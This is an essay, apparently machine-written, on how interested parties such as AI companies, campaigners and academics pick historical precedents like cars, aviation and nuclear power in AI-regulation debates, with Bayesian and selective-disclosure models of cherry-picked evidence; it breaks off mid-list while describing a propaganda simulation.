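# How Interests Shape the Choice of Historical Precedents in AI Safety Debates

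## What it means to argue from a past technology

People debating how to govern artificial intelligence often argue from history. They describe what happened when governments regulated cars, nuclear power, tobacco or the early internet, or left them alone, and draw a conclusion about AI. A *precedent* here is a past technology, or an episode in its history, that someone cites to support a claim about AI.

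People can use the same technology to argue for opposite conclusions. In its Economic Blueprint, OpenAI (2025) used the early history of the car to argue for light nationwide rules in the United States. It claimed that Britain had stunted its car industry with the Red Flag Act of 1865. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published a year and a half later, Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, named cars, airplanes and drugs as the best analogy for AI and called for the government to have the power to block the release of dangerous models.

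### The parts of the argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives a standard form that philosophers use for such reasoning. A source S resembles a target T in certain known respects, and S has some further feature Q, so T also has Q or something like it. In a debate about AI, the source is the past technology and the target is AI. A policy argument also needs a step from what happened then to what governments should do now. It therefore has four parts: the past case, the claimed likeness to AI, the *lesson* (the general claim that the arguer draws from the past case and applies to AI) and the policy.

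| Part | OpenAI | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Past case | Early motoring in Britain and America | Cars, airplanes and drugs |
| Likeness to AI | A young industry of great economic promise | Essential to the economy, but able to kill many people if someone designs or operates it badly |
| Lesson | Strict early rules held Britain back; helpful officials made America the centre of the industry | Products like these need testing and a regulator that can stop unsafe ones |
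| Policy | Common-sense national rules in place of a state-by-state patchwork | Mandatory outside testing of the largest models, and a power to block or reverse their release |

The likeness and the lesson can fail separately. The lesson is a claim about cause and effect in the past case. Resemblances between cars and AI can't settle whether the flag law really held British carmakers back or whether America's size would have let it dominate the industry anyway. The likeness has to concern something that matters to the conclusion. The encyclopedia's cautionary example is the philosopher Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might well have inhabitants because they orbit the sun and turn on their axes as the Earth does. Those similarities are real but have little to do with whether anything lives there.

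Amodei's version has a gap of this kind. In the United States, a new airliner needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration before it can carry passengers, and a new drug needs approval before sale. Carmakers, however, certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the government steps in afterwards with recalls. Of the three technologies Amodei names, the car offers the least support for blocking a product before release, and Amodei uses aviation as the model for regulation.

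How much a precedent has to prove depends on what the arguer uses it for. The encyclopedia distinguishes analogies that only show an idea is worth investigating from those meant to show it is probable. Saying "Aviation suggests that we should look into licensing" claims much less than saying "Aviation shows that licensing will work," and speakers move from the first to the second without much notice. There is no formal test to catch this shift, because nobody has produced an acceptable rule for telling valid analogical inferences from invalid ones.

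### Four choices

Before presenting the argument, the arguer chooses which technology to cite, which episode in its history to use, where to end the story, and which lesson to draw. Together, these four choices are the *selection*. The *candidate pool* is everything the arguer could fairly have cited on the question.

The choice of past technology shapes an argument about AI from the start. Someone who begins with the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb, is already picturing AI as a weapon in a race between states. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), an article on AI and international law, compares three recent books that draw on different pasts. Verity Harding uses the space race, in vitro fertilization and the internet. Waqar Zaidi uses aviation and atomic energy, while Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson cover a thousand years of technology, though mostly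 the period since the industrial revolution. All of these are defensible precedents for AI, but a reader who knew only one of the books would have a different idea of what is normal depending on which one it was.

Two people who cite the same technology may have different episodes in mind, and those episodes can suggest very different policies. In nuclear history, the Manhattan Project suggests a secret national crash programme; the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority, suggests a world body; power-plant regulation suggests an inspectorate; and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 suggests a short list of permitted owners. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 studies, found this variety in the scholarly literature. Some authors use nuclear history as a precedent for controlling a transformative technology,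 others for regulating a safety-critical industry, and others for dual-use capabilities or for something as narrow as the cybersecurity of nuclear facilities.

The choice of where to end a history is easier to overlook, because every history has to end somewhere. An account of the Baruch Plan that ends with its collapse supports the view that rival powers will not share control of a dangerous technology. Continuing the account for two decades, to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, suggests that they will accept some control, though late. *The red flag (not that one)* (2026), an essay on the academics' blog Crooked Timber, also continues the history of British motoring past the point where OpenAI's account ends. Britain scrapped its speed limits for cars in 1931. In 1934, when barely one household in ten owned a car, cars killed more than 7,000 people, about 70 per cent of them pedestrians and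 cyclists. A 30 mph limit for built-up areas followed in 1935, this time with enforcement, and deaths fell by more than 10 per cent in the first year. The essay then discusses Australia's compulsory seat belts and concludes in favour of controls on AI.

That longer story is better history, but it still supports more than one lesson. Britain also introduced compulsory driving tests in 1935, so the speed limit cannot explain the whole fall in deaths, and someone who wanted to license the users of AI instead of its makers could cite the same fall. People can likewise disagree about whether nuclear power-plant regulation shows that strict licensing kept American reactors safe or that it made them too expensive to build. Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, takes the favourable view in *Slippery slop*. She offers railroads and nuclear energy as technologies that America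 both built and regulated successfully, and concludes that AI companies should not police themselves.

People can draw different lessons from the same institution. David Sacks, a technology investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, dismissed the idea of an AI regulator as "a DMV for AI", referring to the state departments of motor vehicles, which Americans associate with queues. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that most people are glad somebody licenses drivers and checks that vehicles are roadworthy. Kahn also answered the worry that regulation would hand China the lead by pointing out that the United States won the Cold War while keeping fairly strict rules on nuclear material. That is true, but it shows only that a country can win under strict rules, not that rules on AI would leave the United States at no disadvantage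 in a race with China.

### Who counts as an interested party

An *interested party* is a person or body that gains or loses money, power or reputation, or whose mission is helped or harmed, by the conclusion the precedent supports. AI companies are the obvious example, though fewer rules are not always in their interest. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) grants that industry leaders ask for regulation, but objects that they want to design it themselves. Sacks, who has his own interests here as an investor, has gone further and accused Amodei of regulatory capture, meaning the use of fear to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. Kahn reports Amodei's reply that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow the leading companies and spare small ones, with exemptions based on revenue or training costs. This answers part of the charge,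 since an exemption protects a start-up, but a large company that already runs the required tests would still spend less to comply with a testing law than a large rival that does not.

The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists," a term that Reason's *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All* (2026) applies to two competing bills on driverless cars. During Prohibition, Baptists supported limits on alcohol out of moral conviction, while bootleggers supported them because they sold it illegally. The Baptists made the rule respectable, and the bootleggers added political influence. Both groups are interested under the definition used here, since even a sincere person who has given years to a cause has a reputation and a mission that depend on the outcome.

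A group that exists to prevent an AI catastrophe also has a stake in the choice of precedents, because it loses donors, recruits and part of its purpose if the best ones turn out to be false alarms. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* is a crowdsourced collection of comparisons for people who explain AI risk to the public. Its compiler warns that anyone who uses analogies as evidence must cover the whole class of comparable cases and not cherry-pick. The compiler also promises to scrutinize analogies that express scepticism about AI risk, on the ground that many are poor and not in good faith. That may be true of the average submission, but scrutinizing only one side's analogies will slant the collection, whatever the reason for doing so.

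Academics have interests too, though usually smaller ones. The nuclear review concludes that research of the kind it surveys remains indispensable to global AI governance. That may be true, but the conclusion also favours the people who do that research. A government agency may gain staff and powers from one reading of a past disaster, or lose standing from another if it was supposed to prevent the disaster. These interests don't make an argument wrong, and Amodei's comparison with aircraft would be just as good or bad if someone with nothing at stake had made it. An interest is a reason to check how someone chose a precedent, but any conclusion about the precedent has to rest on other evidence.

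### Selection, error and lying

Interested parties sometimes get facts wrong and sometimes lie, but selection is a separate fault because a selective history may contain no false statements. An error is a false statement that the speaker believes. *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts from the dictionary definition of lying as making a false statement with the intention to deceive, though it finds problems with that definition, and no definition is universally accepted.

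Using a historical precedent selectively is closest to paltering, which Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) define in *Artful Paltering* as the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression. They distinguish it from lying by omission, which is passive. A lobbyist who knows about the road deaths of 1934 is paltering if they tell the story of the Red Flag Act to give the impression that road rules only ever did harm. An official who repeats the lobbyist's briefing in good faith also misleads the audience, but without paltering. *Lying, deception, and related concepts* defines deception, roughly, as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs, and the official has no such intention.

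It can be hard to tell whether a claim about a past technology is false or only misleading. *The only thing we have to fear is government AI intervention itself*, an opinion piece in the Idaho State Journal, argues against a federal AI agency. It credits competition with the success of the automobile and adds that government made rules for the road but did not assume control over the car itself. On a plain reading, the claim about government is wrong, because federal standards for car design date from the 1960s. The claim is accurate if it means only that no official approves each model before it goes on sale, but it would still mislead a reader who has never heard of the standards.

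True statements can be very misleading, at least in a model. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) describes a computer simulation in which honest scientists test two theories while a propagandist passes on to policymakers only the real results that favour the worse one. Nobody fakes or suppresses results within the scientific community. Under many settings, the scientists converge on the truth while the policymakers become nearly certain of the falsehood. The simulation shows that this can happen, but not how often it does, and past technologies are not repeated experiments. Still, it explains why checking each fact in a historical argument is not enough, because the checker also needs to know which other precedents could have been chosen.

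### Maas's review and later surveys

The standard catalogue of comparisons for AI is Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023), which collects 55 of them and sorts them by what they emphasise: what AI is (a brain, a black box), how it works (an evolutionary process), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal), what people use it for (a weapon, an adviser) and what side effects it has (a pollutant). Maas treats metaphor and analogy as more or less interchangeable, so most of the 55 are not precedents in the sense used here. A few of the comparisons, including nuclear weapons, electricity and the internal combustion engine, have a history of regulation, which "AI is a brain" does not.

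Maas argues that comparisons can affect policy at five stages:

- **Innovation.** Describing electric vehicles as computers on wheels arguably helped to keep engineers and investors interested after General Motors cancelled its electric car.
- **The study of impacts.** A comparison influences which academic disciplines take up a technology and what tools they bring.
- **The regulatory agenda.** Vivid accounts of injuries helped the campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines, though similar appeals did less for the campaign against "killer robots".
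- **Policymaking.** Early debates about nanotechnology leaned on asbestos and genetically modified crops, and proposals for a world AI body borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency or the physics laboratory CERN.
- **Legislation and the courts.** Artists suing the makers of image generators call the systems collage tools, which suggests copying; defenders prefer an art inspector who takes measurements, which suggests that no copying took place.

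These examples come from case studies, many of them reported with an "it has been argued", and they do not measure how much difference a comparison made. Maas thinks an analogy cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose, and does not try to find the right one. The review ends with questions to ask about any comparison: what it emphasizes, what it hides, what the alternatives were, and what follows for regulation. The last question includes which coalitions a metaphor helps or hinders. None of the questions is directly about who chose the comparison and what they stood to gain.

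Later work comes closer to that. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, a blog survey of several dozen studies, mostly from 2025, describes a field moving from lists of metaphors to criticism of their social effects, and then to their use in teaching. One critical article in the survey, by Olivia Guest and colleagues, compares AI to tobacco and combustion engines as a technology that society struggles to control. This is itself an argument from precedent, made by academics with a position to defend. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) is more direct about power, and places AI metaphors in a line with older phrases such as "clean coal" and "precision bombing". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) collects arguments that human-like metaphors mislead scientists as well as the public. But the blog survey found no academic analysis of the metaphors of AI safety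 itself, such as "guardrails" and "alignment", and no history of AI metaphors since the 1950s.

Cheng and colleagues, in *From tools to thieves* (2025), asked a nationally representative sample of Americans for their own metaphors for AI and collected more than 12,000 over twelve months. According to Making Science Public, the warmth and competence implied by these metaphors predicted how much people trusted AI and whether they adopted it, even after controlling for demographics. This has been taken as evidence that metaphors can manipulate trust. It may be, but the same result would appear if people who already trusted AI chose friendlier metaphors.

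## Whether precedents shape opinions or are chosen to defend them

Friendly metaphors may make people trust AI, or people who already trust AI may pick friendly metaphors. The same uncertainty applies to precedents. When a company that would profit from light rules cites an industry that flourished under them, it may have chosen the precedent to suit its interest, or its leaders may have believed that version of history long before they had anything to gain from it. They may even have gone into the business because of that belief.

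### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that people know a past case, notice that it resembles AI and reason from there to a policy. They may instead settle on a policy first, out of interest, ideology or loyalty, and then look for a case to defend it. A person's outlook or training may also produce both the policy preference and the choice of precedent, without either causing the other. An engineer who has spent twenty years in aviation safety will probably think of crash investigations when AI comes up and also favour inspectors. A software founder may think of the early internet and favour leaving developers alone.

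Several kinds of evidence could help to separate these explanations.

| Evidence | Precedent forms position | Position selects precedent | Shared outlook produces both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The precedent comes up before the policy is settled | The precedent comes up afterwards | Both go back to early training or experience |
| Private discussion | People argue over the precedent in detail | The precedent is mostly for public use | People take the precedent for granted |
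| The party's interest changes | Precedent and position stay the same | Both change | Both stay the same until the people change |
| The history turns out to be wrong | The position weakens | A new precedent replaces the old one | The position mostly survives |

Interest can play a part in all three. A company doesn't need to tell its staff which history to believe if it hires people who already believe the version that suits it. A change of precedent doesn't by itself show whether the precedent shaped the opinion or was chosen to defend it. OpenAI pointed to international nuclear inspection in 2023 and to early cars in 2025, but it may have changed its mind.

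### Vietnam and the Gulf War

The best-known studies of these explanations are about war. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, argues that leaders use historical analogies to think as well as to justify themselves. The book draws on declassified documents and interviews with senior officials to explain why the United States went to war in Vietnam in 1965. Three analogies mattered most: the Korean War; the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia; and Dien Bien Phu, where the French lost their own war in Vietnam in 1954.

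The Munich analogy could explain why officials wanted to fight in Vietnam, but so could ordinary anti-communism. The Korean analogy is better evidence that precedents shape opinions, because it helps explain how they fought. China had entered the Korean War in 1950 after American troops advanced towards its border. Officials who remembered this in 1965 increased the bombing gradually and rejected heavier options that might have brought China in again. A general wish to stop communism does not explain this restraint. However, President Johnson's domestic interests could also explain it, since a bigger war would have endangered his social programmes. Interviews given years later are weaker evidence than documents from the time, because former officials would rather be remembered as having reasoned from history than as having followed the president's mood.

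Taylor and Rourke (1995), in *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Congress. They examined how the Munich and Vietnam analogies affected members' decisions on Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War. Supporters of the war compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler, while opponents feared another Vietnam. Taylor and Rourke found that ideology and party determined members' decisions, and that members mostly used the analogies to justify those decisions afterwards. The House authorized force by 250 votes to 183 (CFR, *TWE Remembers*), with nearly every Republican voting yes and about two-thirds of the Democrats voting no.

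It is hard to use ideology to rule out the influence of history, because history can shape ideology. Suppose the Vietnam War turned a young man against military intervention in 1970, and he voted against the Gulf War as a congressman in 1991. His ideology would predict his vote, and the Vietnam analogy would seem to add nothing, even though his ideology came from Vietnam. Taylor and Rourke's result is good evidence that the analogies had little independent influence during the debate itself, but it can't show that history had no part in forming the members' views.

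David and Prémont, two political scientists who write about the Iraq war, present the two studies as opposing views of what analogies do. The studies may both be right about their own cases. Khong studied a small group of officials who argued in private and had to choose among several ways of fighting a war. The other study looked at members of Congress, who had to vote yes or no in public, under pressure from their parties. Most AI precedents that outsiders can read come from testimony, essays and policy papers, which are closer to the congressional debate. Precedents in such documents are likely to look like justifications whatever their writers were thinking.

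*Historical analogies, generational effects, and attitudes toward war* used the Gulf War debate to test, with national data, the sociologist Karl Mannheim's theory that the events people live through when young shape the outlook of a whole generation. Under this theory, people who grew up during the Second World War would think of Hitler, and those who came of age in the 1960s would think of Vietnam, regardless of what either group stood to gain.

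But people who live through the same events don't always draw the same lesson from them. The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr., whom David and Prémont quote, called the past "an enormous grab bag with a prize for everybody." FPRI's *History and Foreign Policy* (2016) observes that both hawks and doves invoke Vietnam, partly because historians still disagree about whether the United States could have fought the war more successfully. In 2009, the Obama administration was deciding whether to send more troops to Afghanistan. According to Brands and Suri's *Introduction* (2016), military leaders concluded from Lewis Sorley's history of Vietnam that the army could master counterinsurgency with enough time and support. Sceptics in the White House were reading Gordon Goldstein's *Lessons in Disaster*, which suggested that presidents should resist their generals.

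### Irrelevant cues and unwelcome evidence

Experiments can show whether a reminder of the past changes a judgment, because the experimenter decides who gets the reminder. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich reported three such experiments in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981). In two of them, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated imaginary college players and gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional who played the same position.

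In the third experiment, 42 political science students recommended a response to an imaginary international crisis. Some read a version with hints of the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. In the Vietnam version, the refugees fled in small boats and the briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall, named after Johnson's secretary of state. None of these details was relevant to what the United States should do, but students who read the Second World War version recommended more forceful action.

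This is fairly direct evidence that a precedent can form a position, even when nobody argues from it openly. But the samples were small, and the participants had no previous opinion about the imaginary players or crisis and nothing to lose by their answers. An AI company or campaign group that has defended a policy for years already has an opinion and has something to lose by changing it.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied people who did have positions to defend. In research collected in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked specialists on the Soviet Union to imagine that a team working in the Kremlin archives had found new documents about a disputed question, such as whether the country could have avoided Stalinism. The documents supported one side for some of the specialists and the other side for the rest. Specialists were harder on the research when it contradicted their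 views, questioning whether the documents were authentic or representative and doubting the researchers' competence and motives. This double standard was stronger among those who liked to explain events with one big theory.

Some of this is reasonable, because a person with good grounds for a belief should want more evidence to give it up than to keep it. But Tetlock's specialists raised objections to the method that they would not have raised if it had produced an answer they liked. They also had little money at stake, so a scholar with a favourite theory can treat history much as a lobbyist would. So can a researcher who has spent ten years warning about AI or dismissing the warnings.

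### Do precedents persuade the public?

Even if a party picks its precedent only to defend a view it already holds, the choice matters if audiences respond to it. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) is the largest test of whether they do, with three experiments on 4,444 Americans. Participants read about an imaginary crisis in 2030 and the president's response to it. The response was the same in every version of a given crisis, but in some versions the president defended it with a historical analogy. For example, the president compared a Chinese invasion of Taiwan to Munich, or a Chinese base in Panama to the Cuban Missile Crisis.

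On average, an analogy raised the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points, compared with giving no reason. The effect generally held for Democrats and Republicans, and for hawks and doves. Belief that the policy would succeed rose by 7.8 points. The largest change, 14.2 points, was in how favourably people judged the president's qualities, measured with questions about traits such as competence and knowledge of history. Speakers may therefore benefit from citing history even if the audience learns little from it.

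Analogies also persuaded people more than an appeal to the president's gut feeling, but no more than the recommendation of government experts. A single experiment made that comparison, with 1,469 people divided among four groups, so it could have missed a modest difference. The published version, *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (2026), adds that other kinds of justification persuade people in similar ways. Much of the effect of analogies may therefore come from hearing any respectable reason.

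Two of the analogies had no significant effect. In a scenario about a crisis over Iran's nuclear programme, the president ordered a limited strike and cited either Vietnam or the American war in the Philippines as a warning against overthrowing the government. Blair and colleagues suggest that these analogies failed because they counted against overthrowing the government without directly supporting a limited strike. If they are right, the story of the Red Flag Act might persuade people that strict early rules are foolish without persuading them to support any particular national law on AI.

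No published experiment seems to have tested whether comparing AI with nuclear weapons, electricity or any other past technology changes support for regulating it. The closest evidence is AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters. In that poll, 68 per cent preferred a formal review of AI "like new drugs" to a light-touch approach, and 65 per cent supported a formal review before release when the question didn't mention drugs. The difference is smaller than the poll's margin of error of 4.2 points. Also, the first question offered a choice between two approaches, while the second asked about a single proposal. The institute wants more oversight of AI, which is a reason to read the wording of its questions carefully.

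Other experiments show that the way people describe AI can change opinions about it, but they don't use precedents:

- Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed messages about AI's environmental effects to a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. Positive messages reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies.
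- Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, found more support for AI among people who read about it as social progress than among those who read about it as a Pandora's box. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference by themselves.
- Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested messages on American state legislators. Stories about AI increased their engagement with AI policy by 34 per cent over a control message, and expert information increased it by 28 per cent. Engagement is a long way from a vote, and the stories were about AI's effects on society.

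Campaigners who test their messages also seem to have used comparisons other than historical precedents. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that interviewers tried out seven metaphors, including steroids, a telescope and a rigged game, none of them a case from the history of regulation.

Researchers could test this directly by describing the same AI law to all participants and randomly varying whether its sponsor compares AI to nuclear power, compares it to cars, cites experts or gives no reason. The effect on overall support for regulation might be small, because support is already high. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that even the less popular designs for regulation scored above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. Precedents may have more influence on which kind of regulation people prefer, and on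 the legislators who write the details.

### What a convenient precedent proves

The studies do not rule out any of the three explanations, so a match between a party's precedent and its interest is weak evidence of bad faith. Suppose that half the parties to a debate choose their precedents cynically, and that 90 per cent of the cynical parties cite a case that suits their interests. Suppose that 60 per cent of the sincere parties do so too, because people tend to work for organizations whose outlook they share. Learning that a party's precedent suits its interest then raises the probability that the party is cynical only from 50 to 60 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the result will be similar whenever sincere people also tend to cite convenient cases. The same reasoning applies to a safety organization that cites a nuclear accident in an appeal for funds.

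Stronger evidence that a party chose a precedent to defend its opinion would be a private memo that contradicts its public story, or the party dropping the precedent as soon as someone uses it to support a rule the party dislikes. Even then, motives within one camp can differ. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* accepts that some people who warn of a race with China sincerely believe in it, while others want government contracts or looser regulation. The article also argues that the story misrepresents China's AI priorities, which is a better objection because it would hold whatever the motives were.

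Rejecting an argument only because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. When the objection is that the speaker has something to gain, philosophers also call it a circumstantial ad hominem. It is a fallacy because the speaker's interest doesn't change whether the premises are true or whether the conclusion follows from them. For example, a carmaker might argue that a safety law raised prices while a campaigner argues that it didn't, and both might have something to gain. If that were enough to refute them, both conclusions would be false, which is impossible because the law either raised prices or didn't.

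A speaker's interest matters when the audience has to trust that the speaker has not left out cases that point the other way. The sensible response is to look for such cases, and a proper search that finds none strengthens the argument.

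## How much a hand-picked set of cases can prove

How much a speaker's omissions matter depends largely on how many cases they had to choose from. Suppose people disagree about whether early regulation harmed 30 per cent or 70 per cent of new industries comparable to AI. Suppose also that an advocate of light rules presents three of these industries, all of which early regulation harmed.

### Three cases out of how many?

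If the advocate drew the industries at random, the chance of getting three harmful cases is 0.7³, or 0.343, under the 70 per cent hypothesis and 0.3³, or 0.027, under the 30 per cent hypothesis. Three such cases are therefore about 12.7 times as likely under the 70 per cent hypothesis as under the 30 per cent one, a figure called the likelihood ratio. Someone who started by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should now be 93 per cent confident in the 70 per cent one.

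Now suppose that the advocate searches a pool of 20 industries and presents three harmful cases whenever the pool contains that many. The audience hears the same three true stories. But even under the 30 per cent hypothesis, a pool of 20 contains six harmful cases on average, and at least three about 96 per cent of the time. Under the 70 per cent hypothesis, it almost always contains at least three. The ratio falls to about 1.04, and the listener's confidence should rise only from 50 to 51 per cent.

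In general, if an advocate shows k harmful cases whenever a pool of n contains them, the likelihood ratio is

P(at least k of n | 0.7) ÷ P(at least k of n | 0.3)

To find P(at least k of n | p), add up C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for every i from k to n, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases from n. For three harmful cases, the results are:

| Size of the pool | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in the 70 per cent hypothesis, starting from 50 per cent |
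|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.7 | 93% |
| 4 | 7.8 | 89% |
| 5 | 5.1 | 84% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 20 | 1.04 | 51% |

Three harmful cases are equally weak evidence whether the advocate read all 20 histories or found the three straight away but would have kept looking, because the audience can't tell the two situations apart. Showing more of the pool makes the evidence much stronger. If the advocate had to find ten harmful cases among the 20, success would give a ratio of about 20. If the advocate reported on the whole pool and 14 of the 20 industries had suffered, the ratio would be almost 900.

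These figures assume that one of the two hypotheses is true, that the pool is a fair sample of comparable industries, that the cases are independent, and that everyone agrees on which ones count as harmful. The last two assumptions often fail. If three countries copied the same law from one another, they may provide little more evidence than one case, and a single random case gives a ratio of only 2.3. People also disagree about which cases count as harmful, as the dispute over the Red Flag Act shows. If the advocate can present one in five harmless cases as harmful, even three random cases give a ratio of about 5 instead of 12.7.

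### What an audience can infer from silence

An audience can sometimes work out what an advocate has omitted. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a salesman who may conceal any of several pieces of data about a product but may not misreport them. The buyer knows what the salesman wants and can detect any concealment. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes that anything concealed is bad news, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

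The same logic applies to the regulation example if the audience knows that the pool holds 20 industries and lets the advocate present as many as they like. If an advocate has 15 harmful cases but shows only 14, the audience will assume that the other six were not harmful, so the advocate gains by showing the fifteenth. Every advocate therefore shows every harmful case, and the audience learns the true total.

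Readers of a policy paper are rarely in that position. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the observations. The salesman then shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown. An official who has time for only three precedents is in roughly the same situation. But even this official has to know how many cases the advocate held back, and Milgrom left open what happens when nobody can verify that number.

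Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, recounts a 1985 result by Ronald Dye. If an audience can't tell whether a speaker has any evidence, a speaker with bad evidence can keep quiet and pass for someone who has none. Gao's own model extends the problem to speakers with large datasets, who drop observations until what remains looks like the data they would have had if the facts were better. Speakers with plenty of data and unfavourable facts gain from this, while those with little data or favourable facts disclose everything and still face suspicion.

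In the regulation example, an honest researcher loses out after finding only three comparable industries, all harmed, and reporting all three. If the audience thinks the pool was equally likely to hold three industries or 20, the ratio is only about 1.35. Being free to search in private can also hurt advocates themselves. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a speaker who announces one experiment publicly but can run others in secret and disclose only some of the results. This speaker does worse than one who could credibly promise to run only the announced experiment if the audience is unsure enough about how many secret experiments the speaker could run and the speaker would be tempted to run them.

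### Opposing advocates

A debate does not solve the problem. Suppose an advocate of strict rules replies with three industries that early regulation did not harm. In a pool of 20, both sides can find three suitable cases about 96 per cent of the time, and this figure is the same under either hypothesis. The likelihood ratio for the whole debate is therefore exactly 1, which means that the six cases, though true, give the audience no evidence about which hypothesis is right.

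The debate fails because each side may show only three cases from a large pool. With a pool of four, if an advocate shows three harmful cases, the opponent can show at most one harmless case, so the two presentations together reveal the whole pool. A debate without a limit would also work, because one side would list every harmful case, the other would list every harmless one, and the audience would only have to count them.

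Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied when competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. If the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the audience's need to know the subject or see through the parties' tactics. Without such opposition, an unsophisticated or badly informed audience can't generally rely on competition. A sophisticated audience that knows the subject and the parties' interests may not need competition at all. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's simpler description of the 1986 analysis, full disclosure requires that at least one party want the audience to know the truth, whatever it is.

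That condition can easily fail in a debate about AI. An AI company and a government agency may disagree about most things, yet both might prefer to leave out a case in which a regulator and an industry together hid a danger. Someone in the debate has to gain from mentioning the case and have the time and money to find it. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosure is costly, additional speakers can leave an audience worse off, because each discloses less when others disclose more. Archival research is costly in this sense, and a small campaign group may reasonably hope that a larger one will do it.

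### When selection leaves the audience better informed

A selected sample can be more informative than a random one of the same size. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares a few random observations with the same number of the highest observations from a larger sample. The audience learns more from the highest observations if the random variation follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, but less if it follows an exponential distribution, which produces extreme values more readily.

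Choosing the highest values raises the observations and also changes how widely they vary. When noise is normally distributed, the highest of many draws falls within a fairly narrow range, so an audience can subtract the expected exaggeration and get a more precise estimate than it would from one random draw. This is why letting candidates choose which exam questions to answer can make an exam more informative. But the audience must make the right correction. In an earlier version of the article, Di Tillio and colleagues (2018) say that the main result concerns selection that the audience anticipates.

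Selection can help in the regulation example too. Suppose the audience knows that the pool held five industries, and accepts the 70 per cent hypothesis only if the advocate can show three harmful cases. The advocate can do this only when most of the pool is harmful, so the audience in effect learns what the majority of the five cases show. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the audience will reach the wrong conclusion 16 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent if it sees three random cases and goes with the majority. Three harmful cases picked from a pool of five are weaker evidence than three drawn at random, but an advocate's failure to produce them is much stronger evidence against the 70 per cent hypothesis. With a pool of 20, the advocate can almost always find three harmful cases, and the audience will be wrong 48 per cent of the time.

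In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested how people behave in this situation, with 414 students in New York. In each round, a sender knew whether an urn was red or yellow and saw lettered balls drawn from it. In a red urn, 45 per cent of the balls were marked A, compared with 10 per cent in a yellow one. The sender could show a receiver one ball in some versions of the experiment and up to three in others, and earned more if the receiver thought the urn was probably red. The receiver knew how many balls the sender had to choose from, and earned more for an accurate guess.

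Receivers discounted selected evidence, but not enough. When they saw a single A, their average estimate of the probability of a red urn was 82 per cent if it was the only ball drawn and 64 per cent if the sender had chosen it from 50. Yet 50 draws from a yellow urn will include at least one A more than 99 per cent of the time. An A was still some evidence of a red urn in the experiment, because a minority of senders refused to show good balls from a yellow urn. Allowing for this, receivers' guesses were about ten percentage points too high when the sender chose one ball from 50.

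Farina and colleagues also measured how closely the guesses followed the true colour, with 1 meaning perfectly and 0 not at all. The figure was 0.59 when senders could show all three of three balls, 0.62 for three out of ten and 0.15 for three out of 50. The small rise at ten could be due to chance, but the messages did contain more information there, which the receivers failed to use. The fall at 50 is much too large to be due to chance. Audiences for historical arguments have a harder task than these students, since they seldom know the size of the pool and nobody tells them afterwards whether they were right.

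### Sharing only genuine studies

The propagandist in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* exploits an audience that doesn't discount selection at all. The model takes its inspiration from the American tobacco industry, which in 1954 sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasized favourable research on smoking. It works as follows:

1. Scientists compare two treatments. They know that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B actually works slightly more often, say 55 per cent of the time, but the scientists know only that its success rate is either 55 or 45 per cent.
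2. Each scientist starts with a random level of confidence in B. Those who think it is probably better try it, say on ten patients. The others stay with A and produce no new evidence.
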